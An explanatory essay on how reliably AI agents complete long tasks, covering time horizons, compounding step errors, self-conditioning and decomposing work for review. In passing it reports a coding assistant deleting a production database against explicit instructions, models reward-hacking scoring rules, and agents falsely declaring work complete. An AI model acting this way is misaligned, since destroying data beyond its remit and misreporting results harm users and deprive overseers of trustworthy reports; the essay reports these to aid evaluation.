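# How reliably language models carry out long tasks, and what splitting and reviewing the work changes

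## Long tasks, failures and reviewable parts: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing and code, then train it further to follow instructions. The first products were mostly chatbots, which answer a question and stop. Developers have since connected the models to tools such as a file editor, a command line and a web browser. With these tools, the best models can finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not every time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains and growing difficulty in measuring them.

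People who give a model a long job worry about how often the result will be bad and how they would find out. The usual remedy is to split the job into pieces and check each one before continuing.

Suppose a company bills its customers with code that depends on an old payment library, a package of ready-made code that other programs call. The library's maker has stopped updating it, so the company wants to switch to a new one. A skilled programmer who has never seen the company's code would need eight hours to do this. The work takes forty steps. The early steps are to find every place where the code calls the old library and to write a few shared functions. One of these functions converts amounts of money, because the old library stores a price as 19.99 dollars and the new one as 1999 cents. Most of the remaining steps each involve rewriting one place in the code, such as the part that handles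 monthly invoices, sales tax, discounts, refunds or failed card payments. The last few steps are to update the tests and rerun a past month's billing, so that someone can compare the results with the invoices customers received. This is an ordinary job. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, lists large code migrations among the tasks that keep a model working for tens of minutes to several hours.

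### How an agent works through a task

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on the result of each action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model generates new tokens. The response is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

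The software around the model is called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"). It gives the model tools, runs the loop and manages the text that the model receives. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's test score always reflects the model and the scaffold together.

The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including its own earlier output. Within a run, it is the model's only record of what it has done. If the agent in the billing job writes a conversion function that drops fractions of a cent, the function and any remark that it works stay in the context for every later step.

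The context also has a maximum size. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) explains that tool results, reasoning and messages accumulate in it until the agent reaches the limit. Scaffolds commonly handle this by compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and then continues with that summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details that turn out to matter later. By step thirty of the billing job, the agent may be working from a summary of what it did at step six.

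### Three measures of length

People call a task long for different reasons. It may take many steps, where a step is one action or one small piece of output. It may involve a lot of text, which developers count in tokens. Or it may have a long human time, meaning that a skilled person would need many hours to do it.

These measures often rise together, but they can differ greatly for the same task. A programmer might spend all day finding out why a customer's invoices are a cent too high and then fix the problem by changing one line, so the job takes a lot of human time but produces little output. Printing every invoice from the past ten years produces millions of words but takes only one command and a minute of a person's attention. An agent that renames a function in three hundred files, one file at a time, takes at least three hundred steps to do what a person does with search-and-replace.

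The last case also shows that the number of steps depends on who does the work and how. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically take fewer actions than people because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. The forty steps of the billing job are therefore pieces of output, such as one rewritten function. An agent might produce each with one tool call or a dozen.

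Human time has become the most common measure of task length because it puts very different tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define a model's time horizon, which is the human time of the tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of known human time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent runs for eight hours.

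METR times hired professionals who are experienced but have no previous knowledge of the project, so its figures are closer to what a new employee or a freelancer would need than to what the code's author would need. The eight hours of the billing job are also a newcomer's hours. METR's figures are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts, and that it had to use an estimate for some tasks because no person succeeded at them.

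The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

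The choice of measure for task length affects any claim about how errors build up. The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, meaning that a model is equally likely to fail in every unit of a task's length. But a rate that is constant per step is also constant per hour of human time only if every step takes a person about equally long. Step accuracy is the share of steps that a model gets right, given that the earlier steps were right. The condition is needed because a correct refund function can still pay out the wrong sum if it relies on a conversion function that the model got wrong in an earlier step.

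### When a long task is really one task

METR considers solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Nor does it consider finding a few facts in ten million words of text a long task. Either job can easily be split among many people, or many copies of a model, who never need to talk to each other. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

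A long task in the strict sense has parts that depend on one another. In the billing job, a wrong conversion function damages nearly everything after it, whereas a wrong answer to problem 12 doesn't affect problem 13. Most real work, including the billing job, has both dependent and independent parts. The discount code and the code for failed card payments have little to do with each other, so two programmers could rewrite them at the same time once the shared functions exist.

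Skill at the parts of a task is a poor guide to success at the whole, in large part because the parts depend on each other. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail and concludes that competence at sub-tasks does not reliably add up to end-to-end success. It cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, planned trips of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 met single constraints far more often than it met all of them together, and only 0.6% of its final plans succeeded. Current models are far stronger, so the figure is of historical interest, but it shows how wide the gap between meeting single constraints and meeting all of them can get.

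METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last for months need collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

### What counts as failure

The simplest failure is a wrong result, such as when the new billing code charges the wrong sales tax. The result may also be incomplete, for example if the agent converts the invoices but stops before the refunds.

Work can also pass every test and still be unusable. The agent might copy the conversion code into thirty files instead of writing one shared function. Every invoice would come out right, but the company's programmers would refuse to take on the code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says that automated tests help verify that code functions, but people still have to judge whether it suits the wider system. METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead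 of relying on automatic scoring alone.

A false report of success is a separate problem because it can hide any of the others. An agent's run normally ends when the model sends a final message, such as one saying that the migration is complete and all tests pass. The loop stops on that message whether or not it is true. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

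Failures also differ in how much harm they do, which a success rate doesn't measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts harmless failures, such as a badly formatted answer, with catastrophic ones. It cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Similarly, billing code that quietly charges some customers twice is much worse than code that crashes at once and takes an afternoon to fix, but each counts as one failed task.

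Scoring rules can misjudge a run in either direction. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, which the test counted as a failure. METR looks for the opposite problem, reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring rules without doing the real task. How suspect runs are scored can affect a measurement more than anything else. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours when flagged behaviour counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

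### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may complete the billing job on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday with the same instructions. Models generate tokens partly at random, and an early difference stays in the context and can change the rest of the run. Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same result each time it runs the same task.

Researchers use two measures with similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with more attempts. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, so it falls. Which measure matters depends on the work. The company needs to migrate its billing code only once, so pass@k is relevant if the company can run the agent five times and tell which result is good. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that answers refund requests all day, because each customer gets only one attempt.

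The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks with one that fails equally often but unpredictably. A company can give the tasks the first agent fails on to people, but it has to check all of the second agent's work.

### Parts that someone can review

Decomposition means dividing a task into parts that can be done and checked separately. Each part has its own input, output and test of correctness. A part can include several steps, so the company could treat the billing job as forty parts or as five. Someone may set the parts in advance, with a check between one part and the next. Anthropic recommends this for tasks that divide cleanly, because it makes each call to the model easier, although the result takes longer to arrive. When nobody can list the parts in advance, a model can divide the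 task as it works and give the parts to other copies of itself.

A review is a check of a part's output, by a person or a machine, before the work continues. Its catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that it detects. This rate doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The rate also depends on the kind of fault. If the company reruns last year's refunds through the new code and compares the amounts, it will catch most arithmetic errors but miss a mistake in a type of refund that no customer requested last year.

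A part is much easier to review when it has a clear input, so that the reviewer knows what the agent had to work with and what it had to do. The part should also meet Anthropic's standard for a good test task, which is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. Anthropic's guide gives the counterexample of a task that asks for a script without naming the file to put it in. An agent can fail this task through no fault of its own, because the tests look for the script in one particular place.

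The output must also be bounded. "Rewrite the refund function so that it uses the new library" produces one function that a reviewer can read in full. "Modernise the billing system" could lead to changes anywhere, and the reviewer would first have to find them.

Finally, testing a part has to take less effort than redoing it, or the company might as well have given the part to the reviewer. Some tasks are checkable, meaning their results can be tested automatically, as with code that has a full set of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* names programming and mathematics as fields where correctness is easy to verify this way. A market survey is harder to check, because experts may disagree about whether it is comprehensive. The billing job contains both kinds of work. A computer can compare a year of refunds in minutes, but a programmer has to read the new code to judge whether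 it will be easy to maintain.

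## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose the agent in the billing job gets each of its forty steps right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The probability that it gets the first two steps right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The probability that it gets all forty right, and so completes the job correctly, is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. The agent would therefore complete the 40-step billing job without error 67% of the time if its accuracy per step were 99%, and 96% of the time if it were 99.9%.

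The same formula gives the number of steps, n, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to relate step accuracy, p, to the length of task a model can manage.

| Step accuracy | Success on 40 steps | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 80% success |
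|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 67% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that number, and cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 69 to 693.

Modest gains in step accuracy can look dramatic on long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise. On a 500-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.7% to 61%.

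Sinha and colleagues also calculate the step accuracy a model needs to keep doubling the length of its runs. At a 50% success rate for the whole run, going from one step to two requires raising step accuracy from 50% to 71%, while going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising it only from 98.9% to 99.5%. Scores on short tests can therefore appear to level off while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. The later gains aren't necessarily easier to get, because each doubling still requires removing about half of the remaining errors, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

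Requiring high reliability greatly shortens the tasks an agent can complete. With 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent can get through 693 steps half the time, but only ten steps if it must succeed 99% of the time. To finish the billing job 99 times in 100, an agent could make no more than about one error in every 4,000 steps.

### The half-life version

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this model that runs on human time instead of steps. It assumes a constant failure rate per minute of human time. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of human time t is

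success = 2^(−t/T).

This has the same form as p^n, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would have a "step accuracy" of about 99.5% for each minute the task would take a human. Ord calls T, the 50% horizon, the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. How finely the chain is divided makes no difference, so an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work as reliably by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's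 and Tuesday's.

The formula can also be used to convert the 50% horizon, T, into the horizon at any other success rate s, which is T × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about 0.32T, the 90% horizon about 0.15T and the 99% horizon about T/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the length of the billing job, would reach 80% success on tasks of about two and a half hours and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes.

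Ord converted these ratios into delays. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at 89 days, which would cut the delays to about five months and 18 months.

As evidence, Ord plotted exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Judged by eye, the exponential curves fitted about as well overall as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others, though they had only one adjustable number instead of two.

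### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

The sharpest simple test of whether an agent's failure rate is constant compares its two published horizons. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, whatever the agent's ability. Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. tdo (2025) relays METR's figures for the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

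| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon as METR estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

All three fall short. Kwa and colleagues found the same in their original study, where the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

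One model's 50% and 80% horizons can't show whether its failure rate is constant, because the estimates are too uncertain. METR's range for GPT-5's 50% horizon on these tasks was 68 to 281 minutes. With a constant failure rate, that would imply an 80% horizon of anywhere from 22 to 90 minutes. The gap between the two horizons is wider than a constant rate predicts in model after model, which is stronger evidence, but the models took much the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

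Later results mostly agree. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, and a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, calls its 80% performance only average, in contrast to its excellent 50% horizon. In the widest recent comparison, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data. METR models the success rate on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on this curve is T × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of T when β is 1. A constant failure rate would correspond to a β of about 1.2. In METR's current data, Zhao estimated that β was below 1 for 19 of 20 models, so their 80% horizons were less than a quarter of their 50% horizons.

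The size of the gap between the two horizons depends on how the analyst fits the curve, because both are points on the same fitted curve and a small change in its slope widens or narrows the gap. On METR's older data, Zhao's β for GPT-5 was 1.11, which would put the model's 80% horizon at about 40 minutes rather than 25, close to what a constant failure rate would give. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026.

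### Why the gap is wider than the formula allows

The most natural explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy work and one hour on hard work, and half of the tasks at every length are hard. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but across all the tasks its 50% horizon is 156 minutes and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a quarter as long. Hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and easy tasks account for nearly all of the successes at long lengths. On ten-hour tasks the agent succeeds 25% of the time, whereas a single half-life of 156 minutes would give 7%.

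In METR's repeated runs, failures were concentrated on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every task had been equally hard per minute, all six runs would have had the same result on only a few per cent of these tasks.

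Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. This also conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute, under which a 30-minute task would be almost ten times as likely to fail as a 3-minute one. The 80% horizons in the table all fall within that range, so a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in minutes.

Another explanation is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord came round to this view in February 2026, after seeing METR's data fitted with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for failure rates that change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon it reads

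success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls over time, and when k is above 1, it rises. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For GPT-5, a k of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, which is much closer to the measured 25 minutes than the 44 minutes given by a constant rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same k gives 9 minutes, which is too low compared with the measured 15.

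But a k below 1 in data of this kind does not show that the failure rate falls within a task, because mixing tasks of different difficulty produces the same pattern. Ord noted this in a footnote to the 2025 essay, and Zhao later proved that any METR-style curve with β at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. When Zhao simulated such tasks with varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the figure for real agents.

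Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If the rate falls over time, the two one-hour successes are less likely, because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any version of the analysis. The main version suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models in the current data, but none of the ten showed this when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The result also assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task. I think Ord was right that a constant rate doesn't fit the overall curve, but the evidence that an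 agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task is weak.

The shape of the curve matters most for high reliability. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the 99% horizon is two minutes if the failure rate is constant, but seven seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though the two fit the data almost equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

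### What recovery changes

In the formulas so far, a single error makes the whole task fail, but real agents correct some of their errors. If the new refund function crashes, the agent can read the error message and rewrite the function. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older models tended to repeat the action that had failed.

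If an agent repairs a fixed share r of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% step accuracy and 80% of errors repaired, that rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The billing job then succeeds 92% of the time instead of 67%, and the run length that the agent completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 346. Repairing 90% of errors would have the same effect as raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

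A constant failure rate fits the data well, which Ord took as a hint that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. This is weak evidence, because an agent that promptly repairs a fixed share of its mistakes also has a constant, though lower, failure rate. Its success curve has the same shape with a longer half-life.

Repair also depends on detection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure in which a model attempts a step, a check accepts or rejects the result, and the model tries again after a rejection, up to R times. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the results it accepts are wrong, then the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

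[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

Allowing more attempts per step lowers ρ^R, the chance of running out of tries, but doesn't change α, because the procedure never retries a wrong result that has passed the check. In one of the paper's examples, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to twelve tries per step, the success rate is above 95%, and the whole task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

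In the billing job, a check that catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms leaves about 0.2% of accepted steps wrong. Unless something later in the job exposes those errors, the success rate stays at about 92% no matter how many retries the company pays for. To reach 99%, the check would have to catch about 97.5% of errors.

### Which way the other assumptions err

The formula p^n assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, so it usually underestimates the success rate. Suppose that in one run out of ten the agent misunderstands the new payment library and gets half of its steps wrong, while the other nine runs are flawless. Average step accuracy is 95%, which suggests a success rate of 13% on forty steps. The true rate is 90%, and all the failures are in jobs the agent misunderstands.

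Differences in accuracy between steps within a job have the opposite effect, though often a small one. If thirty-nine steps are certain to be right and the conversion function has a 60% chance of being right, average step accuracy is 99%. The job succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 67% if every step were 99% accurate. The practical difference is larger than this seven-point gap, because the company now knows which step to check.

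The formula overestimates success when steps get harder as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls during a run, and Zhao found that making a task longer can lower accuracy even on its opening steps. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. On chains of 24 steps, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a chain of 48, it got all 24 right in only 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

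Qwen3-8B succeeded on 87% of the short chains. Squaring that gives an expected success rate of 76% on chains twice as long, but only 72% of those longer runs were still correct at the halfway point. These were arithmetic exercises, not work with tools, but they are a reason for the company to be wary of using the agent's results on five conversions to predict how it will do on forty steps.

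## What goes wrong inside a long run

An agent's step accuracy often falls as a run gets longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts this decline, and that it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tests, each designed to bring out one way a run can go wrong.

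### Errors that lead to more errors

When an agent fails late in a job, the cause may be a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips are possible. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

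Sinha and colleagues gave this task to seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

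Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. The growing context could have caused this, as could the model's own mistakes in it. To tell the two apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they made more of the earlier answers wrong.

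They call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the effect, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it had before.

Larger models still did worse when their history contained errors. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped as the number of planted errors increased.

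Reasoning before answering helped much more. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models write out their working before each answer, and the software then removes it from the context. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thinking models get additional training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. They also work through each turn from scratch, and their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

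Thinking also lets a model do more in a single reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the values of many words at once, those that answered directly could handle no more than about six words with 80% accuracy. With thinking, the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 handled 120, 432 and 2,176 words respectively.

Telling a model to recheck its previous total before each turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Deleting all but the last few turns from the context helped more. This works for a running total because the next answer depends only on the latest total and the new word, but an agent in the billing job that lost all record of step six would not know how its own conversion function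 rounds.

Self-conditioning also occurs in tasks other than sums. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers already in the context lowered models' performance by 10% to 62%, averaged across several subjects, and that more wrong answers did more harm. Models often repeated the planted mistake, even though the researchers had picked it at random from the multiple-choice options. They also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was right. A model's performance without the planted mistakes was a poor predictor of how easily they misled it.

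Self-conditioning is harder to measure in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household chores resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may never have understood the task.

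### Errors that stay in the files

A thinking model can ignore a wrong answer in its context, but a faulty conversion function stays in the company's code even if the model ignores it.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested more recent models in this position. The agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by using tools to find the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and received confirmation that the entry had gone through. They froze each run two-thirds of the way through and handed it to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. They then measured the share of the next two or three unsolved squares that the new model got right. These squares usually included the one with the wrong value.

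| What the new model received | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The history plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The history plus a note naming the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| A history rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The model did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, even though the rewritten one contained the right answer. The model may have treated the square as finished and moved on. This matters for compaction because if the scaffold's summary lists the conversion function as complete when it still drops fractions of a cent, the agent has less reason to look at it again.

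The experiment had no comparison runs without an error, so it doesn't measure how much harm the original mistake did. The new models also had only 24 steps, and most runs used all of them. But unnoticed errors of this kind were common in the 1,350 runs that supplied the cases. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered.

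### Losing one's place

An agent can also lose its place in repetitive work. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) introduces a test for this called Long-Transduction, in which the model reads a long list and has to write out a transformed version of every row. In the simplest task, it turns "2+4-1" into "2+4-1=5". In others, it sorts short lists of codes, replaces codes with words from a dictionary, or rearranges tables.

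They tested seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on documents of increasing length. A length of 128K means about 128,000 tokens, roughly half of them input and half output. Each model handled 240 documents at each length. Accuracy fell steeply:

| Model | Rows or cells correct at 4K | Rows or cells correct at 128K | Flawless documents at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
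| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |

DeepSeek had 41 flawless documents, 17.1% of its total. If errors were independent, almost none would be flawless, so the errors must be concentrated in certain documents, and partly in certain kinds of work. At the longest length, DeepSeek got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table cells.

Willette and colleagues varied the row labels to test whether the models were losing their place. When the rows were numbered, a model that had just written row 811 could look for the label "812". Without numbers, it had to work out its place from the surrounding text. The work on each row was the same, but at the longest length, removing the numbers cut accuracy by 64% on sorting and 66% on looking up words. Shuffling the numbered rows lowered accuracy less than removing the numbers did, even though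 the model then had to put the rows back in order.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Without labels, the scoring program compares the output with the answers line by line, so a single skipped row can make every later row count as wrong. Willette and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem. For the sorting task without row numbers, they checked whether each line was a correctly sorted list of any codes, even the wrong ones. Models passed this check considerably more often than they produced the correct line, because they could still sort but were no longer reading from the right row.

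In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found a similar split in Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The model processed 400 records one at a time, adding two numbers from each and keeping a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while any effect on the sums was much smaller. In another experiment, Serval replaced one of the model's earlier counts with a number that was ten too high, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, every run returned to the right count within two steps.

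The company could use the same remedy by numbering the forty places in the billing code and having the scaffold, rather than the model, track which ones are finished. Willette and colleagues also recommend stable labels for long lists.

Neither study shows whether reasoning would help, because reasoning was off or minimal in both. Willette and colleagues left out closed models because they often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification in trial runs. An agent with a command line could avoid much of the problem by writing a short program to sort the lists. The results are more relevant to long, repetitive work that needs judgement on every item, such as reading three hundred customer contracts to find those that mention the old payment system.

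### Silent damage to documents

Long-Transduction has a correct answer for every row, which most office work lacks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measure damage without an answer key. They ask a model to change a document and then, in a new session, to reverse the change. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original.

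The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 fields of work, from Python code and accounting to recipes and music notation. The documents are real and mostly a few thousand tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. Each run consists of twenty edits, in ten round trips of an edit and its reversal. A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

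| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 80% |
| o3 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the score on average. The scoring gives more weight to serious changes, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. For example, a recipe loses many points if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g.

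Short trials don't always predict the results of longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty. The losses also don't build up at a constant rate. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% of its score on every round trip, it would have ended at 72%, but it ended at 81%. Differences in difficulty could explain the uneven rate, as with METR's tasks.

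Most of the damage happens suddenly. Laban and colleagues counted a loss of ten points or more in one round trip as a critical failure, and these failures caused about 80% of the damage. Between these failures, many round trips were nearly perfect. A user who found no problems in the first few edits could easily conclude that the rest were safe too.

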